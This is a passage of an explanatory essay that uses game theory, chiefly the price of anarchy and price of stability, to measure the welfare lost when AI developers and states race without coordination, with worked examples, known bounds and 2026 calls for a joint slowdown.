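# Measuring the loss from uncoordinated AI races between developers and states

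## What does it mean to measure the loss from an AI race?

In an AI race, several companies or states build increasingly capable AI systems, and each tries not to fall behind the others. Moving faster leaves less time for testing, weakens safeguards, and raises the chance of an accident that hurts people who had no say in the matter. If every competitor weighs only its own gains and risks, all of them may go faster than any of them would like and end up worse off than under an agreement they could in principle have made. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to measure that shortfall. Researchers compare the outcome of self-interested choices with the best outcome the competitors could have reached together, usually by dividing one by the other. The best-known ratio of this kind is the price of anarchy.

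Two companies, A and B, are enough to show how it works. In game theory they are called players. Each can be careful, spending time and money on safety at the expense of speed, or race, developing as fast as it can. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, simplifies the real situation to much the same two options. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about, such as profit, prestige and its own share of the risk of disaster. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

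| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 2 by being careful too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, since its payoffs are the same. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have had 2 if both had been careful. That outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

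The trouble arises because neither company takes into account how its choice affects the other. This uncounted effect is called an externality. When A switches from careful to racing, A gains 1 and B loses 2, whatever B does, so the pair loses 1 overall. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the observation that selfish behaviour can be wasteful in this way back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

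A welfare function combines the two payoffs into a single number, so that we can compare outcomes for the pair as a whole. The simplest one is the sum, which is 4 when both are careful, 3 when one races and 2 when both race. The outcome with the highest value, here both being careful, is the joint optimum.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

A game can have more than one equilibrium, so there are two natural ratios, one for the worst equilibrium and one for the best:

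$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{welfare at the joint optimum}}{\text{welfare at the worst equilibrium}}$$

$$\text{price of stability} = \frac{\text{welfare at the joint optimum}}{\text{welfare at the best equilibrium}}$$

The table above has only one equilibrium, so it is both the worst and the best, and both ratios are 4/2 = 2. The companies lose half of the welfare they could have had. In general, the share of welfare lost is 1 − 1/ratio, so a ratio of 1 means no loss, a ratio of 2 means half is lost, and a ratio of 4 means three quarters is lost.

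When the numbers are costs, so that smaller is better, the ratio is inverted and equilibrium cost is divided by optimal cost. *The Price of Anarchy* (Robinson, 2004) describes the prisoner's dilemma using prison sentences. Two suspects can each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, they serve six months each. If both confess, they serve five years each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so both confess. They serve a total of ten years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent, so the price of anarchy is 10. Under these conventions for costs and welfare, both ratios are always at least 1, and the price of stability is never larger than the price of anarchy. Some papers invert the welfare ratio, so a result of 3/4 in those papers is a price of anarchy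 of 4/3 under this convention.

Robinson argues for reporting a ratio rather than a difference because a ratio stays the same as the problem grows and does not depend on the unit. Multiplying every payoff in the table by a million dollars leaves the price of anarchy at 2. Adding the same amount to every payoff does change it, which is a weakness. The ratio also requires welfare to be positive, an assumption that the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* makes explicit.

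That assumption can easily fail when a race puts outsiders at risk, because the sum of A's and B's payoffs leaves out everyone else. Suppose each company that races also imposes a loss of 0.5 on the public. The payoff table for A and B is unchanged, so they still race, but welfare including the public is now 4 when both are careful and 1 when both race. The price of anarchy rises from 2 to 4. If the loss is 1 per racing company, welfare at the equilibrium is zero and the ratio is undefined. Anyone who reports a price of anarchy for an AI race has therefore decided whose losses to count, and that choice can affect the figure more than the companies' behavior does.

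The measure, called the price of anarchy, comes from computer science. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed it for systems in which independent agents share a common resource. Its main example was the Internet, where the measure captures how much performance is lost because nobody directs the traffic. In the paper's smallest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its odds, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time both users pick the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The load on the busier link therefore averages 1.5. A coordinator would put the users on separate links, for a load of 1, so the price of anarchy is the ratio of 1.5 to 1, or 3/2.

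The term "price of anarchy" is slightly newer than the idea. In the journal version of their paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) explain that they originally wrote "coordination ratio", and that "price of anarchy" first appeared in Papadimitriou's 2001 paper *Algorithms, Games, and the Internet*. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* gives the same attribution. The *Computer Science and Game Theory* survey credits the 1999 paper with the name too, which seems to be a mistake given Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's account.

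Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst equilibrium deliberately, because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, and they thought this assumed some coordination, since something has to steer the players to the best one. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues returned to the best equilibrium in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* because in many networks a protocol proposes a solution to all users, and each can accept it or defect. The best equilibrium is then the best proposal from which no user will defect, and the price of stability (earlier called the "optimistic price of anarchy") measures the loss that remains under it. For AI developers, the counterpart of the protocol would be a standards body or government that can propose a plan but has no power to punish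 those who reject it.

Both ratios use the joint optimum as a yardstick, so nobody needs to be able to impose it. Papadimitriou told Robinson that economists had never studied such losses systematically because for them the social optimum "is not an option", whereas computer scientists come from centrally controlled systems, where it is the norm. AI developers look more like the economists' case, since no authority sets each company's speed. Both ratios do require that the players reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if they do.

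### A race that trust could stop

In another version of this example, the only change is that two careful companies get 4 each instead of 2, perhaps because customers will pay much more for a technology that nobody has reason to fear.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, 1 against 0. But if B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, 4 against 3. Both being careful is therefore an equilibrium, with a total of 8, and so is both racing, with a total of 2. The price of anarchy is 8/2 = 4 and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. A third equilibrium, in which each company chooses at random with even odds, has an expected total of 4, so it affects neither ratio. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player would choose to be careful if assured that the other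 would be too.

By the price of anarchy alone, the assurance game is twice as bad as the prisoner's dilemma, but it is much easier to repair. Let $p$ be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the assurance game, A expects $4p$ from being careful and $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from racing, so being careful is better when $p$ is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects $2p$ from being careful and $1 + 2p$ from racing. Racing is better by exactly 1 for every value of $p$, so A would race even if it were certain that B would be careful.

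So in the prisoner's dilemma, promises and reassurance do nothing on their own, and somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 on racing would be enough. Racing against a careful rival would then bring 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from being careful, and racing against a racing rival would bring −0.5, which is less than the 0 from being careful. Both companies would therefore be careful, and neither would pay the fine. In the assurance game, the payoffs can stay as they are. Anything that makes each company confident enough that the other will be careful, such as a public commitment or a right to inspect each other's work, can move both from the bad equilibrium to the good one, where neither has a reason to start racing again.

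A price of stability of 1 means that a good and stable outcome exists, but not that the companies will reach it. The ratio also doesn't measure how hard that outcome is to reach. Suppose that the careful company facing a racer gets −10 instead of 0, because falling behind would ruin it. Both equilibria survive with the same totals, so the price of anarchy is still 4 and the price of stability is still 1. But A now needs to be about 92% sure that B will be careful before being careful is its better choice, up from 50%.

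The same split appears in games unrelated to AI. Anshelevich and colleagues describe $k$ users who want to connect the same two points. They can use a link that costs 1 in total or one that costs $k$, and the users of a link share its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. Anyone who moves alone to the cheap link also pays 1, so nobody has a reason to move. With a hundred users, the group pays 100 for something it could have for 1, even though every user would switch if the others did. The price of anarchy is $k$ and the price of stability is 1.

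Online advertising provides an opposite example. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) studies auctions in which each bidder chooses one factor by which to scale down all their bids. ("Pacing" is an advertising term here, unrelated to slowing AI.) Among auctions that have an equilibrium, the worst-case price of anarchy and the worst-case price of stability are both $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58. In the worst auctions, even the best equilibrium loses about 37% of the attainable welfare, so steering bidders towards a better equilibrium cannot reduce that loss.

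The race could also be a game of chicken. If both developers race, each does worse than it would by holding back, so each wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Without randomizing, the stable outcomes have one developer racing and the other holding back, and the two are in conflict over which one has to hold back.

### Which game are the developers playing?

Much of the disagreement about AI races is over which payoff table applies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that acceleration is the better choice whatever competitors do. If they hold back, the company that speeds up may capture the whole market, and if they speed up, a company that holds back becomes obsolete. Since everyone would prefer general restraint, this is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the same payoff table as the view of those who favour racing to artificial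 general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), then rejects it. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that the prize for winning may be smaller than people assume, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Once those effects are included in the payoffs, racing may no longer be in a developer's own interest.

*Against racing to AGI* also warns that only the order of the numbers in its matrices matters. The order is enough to identify the game but not the size of the loss, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants a ratio. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff for mutual care could be any number between 1 and 3 without changing the order, and the price of anarchy would then range from 1.5 to 3. It doesn't fall below 1.5 because, once mutual care is worth less than 1.5 to each company, the largest total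 comes from letting one company race alone. Even good arguments about incentives rarely narrow the payoffs further than that.

A race can also cause no loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in any single round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one gets 2.4 and leaves the other 0.6. As in a prisoner's dilemma, unsafe play is the better choice whatever the other player does, but here the total is also largest when both are unsafe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and in a single round both ratios are 1. A loss is possible only because repeated unsafe play builds up a risk. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect $68(1-p)$ each, where $p$ is the risk they have accumulated by the end. The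 two are equal when $p$ is about 13%. Below that, both players are better off if both are always unsafe than if both are always safe, and above it they are worse off. Whether there is a loss therefore depends on $p$, which nobody knows well for real AI races.

The question became practical in 2026, when people inside the leading companies began to ask for a joint slowdown and to say that none of them could slow down alone. In July, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. It argues that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". One version has 1,171 signatories, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives the number as 1,386. In September, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must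 Pace the Frontier* (2026), and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

These statements that nobody can slow down alone fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In both tables, a company that is careful while its rival races gets 0, when it could have had 1 by racing too. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a laboratory that felt sure its rivals were slowing down would still want to speed up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible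 need for coordination, which players in an assurance game lack. Amodei's insistence on law sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, though a law would also help in an assurance game by giving each company a good reason to trust the rest.

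## Which general bounds on the loss are known?

Nobody knows the real payoffs in an AI race, so a limit on the price of anarchy that holds whatever the payoffs are would be useful. Computer scientists have proved such limits, called bounds, for several families of games. If a family has a bound of 2, no game in it has a price of anarchy above 2. No bound of this kind covers AI races in general, and the usual method of proof shows fairly clearly why.

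### Pigou's two roads

The oldest example is Pigou's. A thousand drivers are going from one town to another, and each can take either of two roads. The wide road takes one minute however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it. Since the narrow road never takes more than a minute, a driver has nothing to gain by leaving it, and everybody taking it is an equilibrium. Each driver then spends one minute, for a total of 1,000 minutes. With 500 drivers on each road, half would spend a minute and half thirty seconds, for a total of 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1,000/750, or 4/3.

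The even split doesn't last because of an externality. A driver who moves from the wide road to the narrow one saves 0.499 minutes. Each of the 500 drivers already there loses 0.001 minutes, which adds up to 0.5 minutes. Drivers count only their own gain, so they move even though the group ends up slightly worse off.

A delay is linear if it is the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of users, neither of them negative. Roughgarden notes that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any number of parallel roads with linear delays, provided that drivers don't choose at random. With steeper delays, the ratio can be much higher. Suppose the narrow road takes $(x/1000)^{10}$ minutes, so that it is almost instant until it is nearly full. All the drivers still take it and spend a total of 1,000 minutes. A planner who sent 213 of them to the wide road would cut the total to about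 285, so the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. An AI race would follow the same pattern if the danger stayed low until almost everyone was racing and then climbed steeply.

### Congestion games and valid utility games

Pigou's roads are a simple congestion game. In the general version, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. Two groups of researchers independently proved that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 if all delays are linear.

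The bound is higher than 4/3 because players' routes can now overlap in complicated ways. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) works through a known example that reaches it. In terms of firms and machines, the example has three firms and six machines. For each machine it uses, a firm pays an amount equal to the number of firms using that machine. Each firm has a good plan that needs two machines, and no two good plans overlap. If all three firms follow their good plans, each pays 2 and the total is 6. Each firm also has a bad plan that needs three machines. If all three follow their bad plans, each firm has one machine to itself and shares each of the other two with one rival, so it pays 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. A firm that switched to its good plan alone would share one machine with one rival and the other with two,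 and would pay 2 + 3 = 5, so it has no reason to switch. The ratio of the two totals is 15/6, or 5/2.

A second well-known bound concerns Adrian Vetta's valid utility games, in which players seek payoffs instead of avoiding costs. The standard example is firms choosing where to build facilities. The games have diminishing returns, so a facility adds less to welfare the more facilities there already are. Each player receives at least what its participation adds to welfare, and the players' payoffs sum to no more than total welfare. If an extra facility also never lowers welfare, every equilibrium has at least half the welfare of the joint optimum, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

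Duplicated research is one kind of loss that fits these conditions. Suppose there are two scientific problems, each worth 1 to whoever solves it first. Laboratory B can work only on the first problem. Laboratory A can work on either, and would always solve the first problem before B. If both work on the first problem, A gets 1, B gets nothing, and the second problem stays unsolved. A would also get 1 by switching to the second problem, so it has no reason to switch, although doing so would raise total welfare from 1 to 2. The ratio of the best total welfare to the equilibrium total is exactly 2, the highest that Vetta's conditions allow.

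An AI race also wastes effort in this way, but it breaks the condition that an extra activity never lowers welfare. Vetta's conditions allow a firm to take customers from a rival, but not to do more damage than the value it creates. A company that starts racing in the prisoner's dilemma does more damage than that, because it gains 1 while its rival loses 2.

### How the proofs work

Roughgarden found that many of these proofs follow one pattern, which he named a smoothness argument. Let $C_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost when the players make the choices $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the total. Take $s$ to be a Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ the joint optimum. Now imagine that player $i$ alone switches to its part of the optimum while everyone else stays put, and write $C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ for what it would pay. Since $s$ is an equilibrium, the switch can't make player $i$ better off:

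$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$$

Adding up these inequalities for all players gives

$$C(s) \le \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$$

The sum on the right doesn't describe any single outcome, because a different player has switched in each term. To get further, the proof has to relate it to the two totals of interest. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, whichever outcomes we take for $s$ and $s^*$, equilibria or not,

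$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \mu\, C(s) + \lambda\, C(s^*)$$

with $\lambda$ above 0 and $\mu$ below 1. Putting the last two inequalities together gives $C(s) \le \mu\, C(s) + \lambda\, C(s^*)$. Moving $\mu\, C(s)$ to the left gives $(1-\mu)\, C(s) \le \lambda\, C(s^*)$, and so

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}$$

Congestion games with linear delays are smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, which gives a bound of (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. To see why, take a road whose delay equals its number of users, and suppose that $z$ players use it under $s$ and $y$ under $s^*$. If one of the $y$ players switched alone, the road would have at most $z+1$ users, including that player. The delays these $y$ players would face on this road, each after switching alone, therefore total at most $y(z+1)$. For all whole numbers from 0 upwards, $y(z+1)$ is at most $\tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2$.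 Since $y^2$ and $z^2$ are the total delays on the road under $s^*$ and $s$, adding up all the roads gives the smoothness condition. In the example with three firms, each of these bounds holds with equality. The delays after the lone switches total 15, and 5/3 of 6 plus 1/3 of 15 is also 15.

For payoffs, the inequalities run the other way. If $\Pi_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $W$ is welfare, the smoothness condition is

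$$\sum_i \Pi_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s)$$

and the price of anarchy is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$. Vetta's games satisfy it with $\lambda = \mu = 1$, which gives 2. A player who switches to its part of the optimum receives at least what it then adds to welfare. Because of diminishing returns, these additions sum to at least the gap between $W(s^*)$ and $W(s)$.

### What if the players never reach an equilibrium?

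AI developers may not be in equilibrium, since their technology and their rivals keep changing. The smoothness argument uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to compare each player's cost with what it would be if that player switched to one particular alternative. Roughgarden showed that the argument still works under a much weaker assumption, that the players are in a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' choices can vary and can depend on each other, but no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so do many other patterns of behavior.

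His example has four players and six machines, numbered 0 to 5, and each player again wants to minimize its load, which is the number of players on its machine. If everyone has a machine to itself, each player's load is 1. Suppose instead that a random draw assigns the players to either machines 0, 2 and 4 or machines 1, 3 and 5, with two players on one machine and one on each of the others. Each player's average load is then 3/2. A player who always used machine 2 would also have an average load of 3/2, so no fixed choice is an improvement, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a very sensible one, because a player sent to machine 2 could move to machine 3 and find it empty.

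The average total is 6 instead of 4, a ratio of 3/2. The 4/3 limit for parallel roads fails here because it relies on further properties of Nash equilibria without random choice. The 5/2 bound, which comes from a smoothness argument, still holds.

Players can reach coarse correlated equilibria by trial and error. A player's regret is its total cost so far minus the total cost it would have had under the best single choice in hindsight. Simple learning rules make average regret shrink towards zero. When every player's average regret shrinks this way, the average cost over time is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum, plus an error that also shrinks. Similar bounds hold for approximate equilibria. For linear congestion games, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 if no player can cut its cost by a factor of more than 1.1 by switching.

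This makes the bounds far more believable for drivers, who choose a route every morning. It helps less with AI. A company may learn over many releases how long to test a model, but it can't learn from repeated catastrophes. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) extends bounds from smoothness arguments to players who don't know each other's preferences, if those preferences are statistically independent. There is no general extension to correlated preferences. AI developers' preferences are probably correlated, since a surprising new result can change every company's view of the prize at once.

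### Does a bound approve of bad outcomes?

Piliouras, Gemp and two other researchers at Google DeepMind object that these guarantees can count badly miscoordinated outcomes as nearly optimal, including some in which every player does worse than it could guarantee for itself. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. If they split evenly, each driver's delay is 50 and the total is 5,000. If they all take the same road, each driver's delay is 100 and the total is 10,000. That is twice the total for an even split, which is within the 5/2 bound. Yet any driver could have secured an average delay of 50.5, whatever the others did, by tossing a coin to choose a road.

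The arithmetic is right, but the bound only limits the total cost of equilibria. An outcome below that limit may not be an equilibrium or a satisfactory result. Putting everyone on one road is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a driver who switched roads would reduce their cost from 100 to 1. Piliouras and colleagues describe the set of near-optimal states as a strict relaxation of coarse correlated equilibria. In this game, every coarse correlated equilibrium has a total cost of at most 5,050, which is 1% above the optimum. For any given driver, one of the two roads must have an average cost of 50.5 or less, so no driver's average cost in equilibrium can be higher than that.

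Their other criticisms are harder to answer. One is that the worst equilibria are often unstable. In the example with three firms, each firm is exactly indifferent between its two plans when the others follow their bad ones. If the two rivals instead follow their good plans with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the bad plan costs $2(q_1 + q_2)$ more than the good one. So if any firm becomes even slightly more likely to follow its good plan, its rivals do better by following theirs. Under the gradual learning rules that the paper studies, firms that start by mixing their plans move away from the bad equilibrium. The 5/2 bound still holds, but it is too pessimistic as a forecast for such firms.

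In the prisoner's dilemma, however, racing is strictly better for a company whatever its rival does, so learning leads towards the bad equilibrium.

The paper also shows that shrinking regret doesn't guarantee sensible play. Suppose two users alternate between two machines, never using the same one at once, and each pays a small, needless fee $\varepsilon$ every round. Each user's cost is then $1 + \varepsilon$ per round. Always using the same machine without the fee would cost 1.5 on average, because the other user would be there half the time. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, neither user has regret in the technical sense, although both waste the fee in every round. The group's total cost still stays within the bound, which doesn't require sensible play.

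Learning can also go wrong because players overreact. Piliouras and colleagues consider a large population choosing between two identical roads whose delay rises with the $p$-th power of traffic. If drivers respond too strongly to recent delays, the traffic swings between the roads. As the response grows stronger, the average delay approaches $2^p$ times the optimum, or eight times for $p = 3$, even though the even split is an equilibrium and is optimal. Roughgarden's theorem doesn't apply because average regret never disappears, since a driver who stayed on one road would have found it almost empty half the time. This is the more serious concern when applying these bounds to companies that overreact to each other's releases, because the guarantee holds only if players learn gradually enough.

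### Why there is no general bound for races

Some bounds exist for contests over a prize and for shared security, but a race in the general sense has none. The prisoner's dilemma is enough to prove it. Keep all the payoffs from the earlier example except those for mutual racing, and replace these with a small positive number $\varepsilon$ below 1:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
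| **A races** | 3, 0 | ε, ε |

Racing is still the better choice in both columns, since 3 is more than 2 and $\varepsilon$ is more than 0. Both companies therefore race and get $2\varepsilon$ in total, when they could have had 4. The price of anarchy is $4/(2\varepsilon) = 2/\varepsilon$, which is 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 200 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. It exceeds any proposed bound when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The price of stability is just as large, because the game has no other equilibrium.

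If both companies are racing and one alone switches to being careful, it gets 0, so the payoffs from lone switches sum to 0. The smoothness condition then requires $0 \ge 4\lambda - 2\varepsilon\mu$, so $\mu$ must be at least $2\lambda/\varepsilon$. Each game still has a finite bound, but no fixed $\lambda$ and $\mu$ work for all of them.

A bound can exist even when a smoothness argument fails. In some network formation games, one player's change of strategy can disconnect the network and lead to infinite costs, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exist. Roughgarden points out that researchers have still bounded the price of anarchy of Nash equilibria in these games by other means. No method can prove a general bound for races, because the dilemma above is a counterexample.

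Even congestion games lose their bound after a small change. Piliouras and colleagues describe two users and two identical machines, where a machine costs $\varepsilon^2$ to use alone and $\varepsilon$ to share. The cost is positive and linear in the number of users, but the line would be negative at zero users, so the 5/2 theorem doesn't cover it. If both users choose by coin toss, the price of anarchy is $(1+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, about 50 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (Amar, 2026), a preprint prepared with AI assistance, also gives a counterexample to the claim that a bound exists whenever costs never fall as use increases.

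These examples all lack a cap on how much one player's choice can hurt the others, relative to what they stand to gain. With such a cap, the loss can be bounded. Suppose that each company can secure at least a share $c$ of its payoff at the joint optimum, whatever its rivals do. Then it must get at least that much in any equilibrium, or it would switch to the choice that secures it. Welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs, so equilibrium welfare is at least $c$ times the optimum, and the price of anarchy is at most $1/c$. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a company can secure 1 out of 2 by racing, so $c$ is 1/2 and the bound is 2, which equals the actual price of anarchy. In the new table, it can secure only $\varepsilon$ out of 2, so the bound is $2/\varepsilon$, which is also exact.

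For a real AI race, $c$ depends on how much a company could keep if all its rivals raced as hard as they could. If the worst they can do is take some of its customers, $c$ might be fairly high. If an accident at a rival could destroy the company too, the company can secure very little on its own, and the bound may be too large to be useful. Even with a high $c$, the bound would cover only the companies' losses, not the public's.

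## What do bounds for contests and shared security say about AI races?

Researchers have proved limits on the loss from uncoordinated play in games that resemble one part of an AI race. In a contest, players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, much as laboratories spend money to be first. In a shared-security game, one player's protection also makes the others safer, much as one laboratory's safety work may protect everybody. Nobody has shown that either kind of game describes AI development, so applying these limits to AI is an analogy whose strength depends on how well the games' assumptions fit the industry.

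### Spending to win a prize

The standard model is the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock and works like a raffle. There are $n$ players, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort. If player $i$ spends $x_i$, all players together spend $X$, and the prize is worth $V$, then player $i$ expects

$$V\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i$$

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by $(X - x_i)/X^2$. The player stops where cost and gain balance:

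$$V\,\frac{X - x_i}{X^2} = 1$$

Every player faces this condition with the same $X$, so they all spend the same amount $x$, and $X = nx$. Substituting gives $x = V(n-1)/n^2$ for each player and

$$X = V\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

for all of them. With a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each, which is half the prize. Ten players spend only 9 each, but together that is 90.

Somebody wins the prize however little the players spend, so if effort has no other use, the joint optimum is to spend almost nothing, and welfare is $V$. In equilibrium, the players spend $V(n-1)/n$ in total, which leaves welfare of $V/n$, so the price of anarchy is $n$. This equilibrium is unique, so the price of stability is also $n$. A larger prize increases spending proportionally and doesn't change the ratio.

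Taken literally, this would mean that five AI laboratories waste four fifths of the prize's value. That conclusion depends almost entirely on assuming that their effort produces nothing useful.

### How much of the effort is wasted?

Suppose that each unit of effort also brings a benefit of $s$ to people outside the contest, such as customers who get better products. The players ignore this benefit, so they spend as much as before, but welfare is now $V - (1-s)X$. As long as $s$ is at least 0 and below 1, the joint optimum is still to spend next to nothing, and the price of anarchy is

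$$\frac{n}{1 + s(n-1)}$$

For ten players, the ratio is 10 if $s$ is 0, about 1.8 if $s$ is 0.5, and 1.1 if $s$ is 0.9. As the number of players grows, the ratio approaches $1/s$, so the loss can grow without limit only if $s$ is exactly zero. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* reports a similar result for games in which several defenders face an attacker. In the simpler models, the price of anarchy rises in proportion to the number of defenders, but only when several parameters are exactly zero. In the general model, it tends to a constant.

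If $s$ is above 1, the players spend too little from society's point of view, and more racing would be an improvement. If effort does harm on balance, $s$ is negative and the limit no longer exists. With three players and an outside harm of 0.25 per unit of effort, the ratio is 6. If the harm is 0.5, equilibrium welfare is zero and the ratio is undefined. People who disagree about AI races often disagree about the sign of $s$, which can't be determined from the contest model.

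Some of the money spent in a contest isn't wasted, because someone else receives it. Johari and Tsitsiklis studied users who bid for a share of a congested resource, such as capacity on a network link. Each user's share is proportional to its payment, so the competition has much the same form as a Tullock contest. Yet the users' total utility is always at least 3/4 of the maximum, which puts the price of anarchy at no more than 4/3. This bound counts the loss from giving some users too much of the resource and others too little, but not the payments, since they go to someone. When laboratories bid up the price of chips or the salaries of researchers, much of the money is likewise a transfer, but the electricity they use to train near-identical models is consumed and does count as a loss.

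Laboratories can also duplicate each other's research, as in the earlier example with two problems. Suppose ten equally able laboratories can each work on one problem. One problem is worth 10, nine others are worth 1 each, and laboratories that solve the same problem share the credit equally. If all ten choose the big problem, each gets 1. A laboratory that moved alone to a small problem would also get 1, so none has a reason to move. The total is 10, but it would be 19 with one laboratory on each problem, so the ratio of the best total to this one is 1.9.

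With more laboratories, examples like this one approach a ratio of 2. In a student report, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) give the same worst-case value for Kleinberg and Oren's model of academic research. They then add a penalty to represent researchers' fear that a rival will beat them to a result, and prove that it lowers the worst-case ratio to below 1.5 for identical researchers who don't choose at random. The ten-laboratory example suggests why, because even a slight dislike of crowded problems would make some laboratories leave the big one. Fear of rivals can therefore reduce duplication if it leads laboratories to work on different problems.

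Contest models capture the prize, the number of rivals and the resources they use up competing. They fit AI less well if several companies can share the market, since a Tullock contest has one winner. They also leave out accidents, because extra effort in a Tullock contest never makes the prize itself dangerous.

### Three developers and one shared risk

Shared-security games start from a danger that all the players face. Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. If they spend $X$ on safety in total, the probability of catastrophe is $e^{-X}$, so each extra unit of spending cuts the risk by almost two thirds.

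A developer that spends one more unit reduces its own expected loss by about $100e^{-X}$. It keeps spending as long as this reduction exceeds 1, so in equilibrium $e^{-X} = 1/100$. The risk of catastrophe is 1%, total spending is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the three expected losses are 1 each. The total cost is therefore about 7.6.

If they acted together, they would count the loss to all three and spend until $300e^{-X} = 1$. The risk would be 1/300, or 0.33%, spending would be about 5.7, and the total cost would be 6.7. The price of anarchy is 7.6/6.7, or 1.13. The total cost is therefore only 13% higher without coordination, even though the catastrophe is three times as likely.

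The price of anarchy gets even closer to 1 as the catastrophe gets worse. If each developer would lose a million instead of 100, it is only 1.06, though the risk is still three times too high. Larger stakes make the developers spend more, which holds each one's expected loss at exactly 1. The excess cost stays at 0.9 while the total cost grows, so the excess becomes a smaller share of the total.

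As in the prisoner's dilemma, counting the public's losses raises the price of anarchy. If the catastrophe would also cause the public a loss of 10,000, the developers still stop at a risk of 1%, but the total cost is now 107.6. At the optimum, the risk is about 0.01% and the total cost is 10.2, so the price of anarchy is 10.5.

If the developers' own costs are all that matters, a short argument bounds the ratio for every game of this type. Let $f(X)$ be each developer's expected loss, and suppose that each further unit of spending reduces it by no more than the one before. In equilibrium, total spending $\bar X$ is the amount that minimizes $f(X) + X$, which is the loss to one developer plus all the spending. If $X^*$ is the joint optimum, then

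$$n f(\bar X) + \bar X \;\le\; n\,[f(\bar X) + \bar X] \;\le\; n\,[f(X^*) + X^*] \;\le\; n\,[n f(X^*) + X^*]$$

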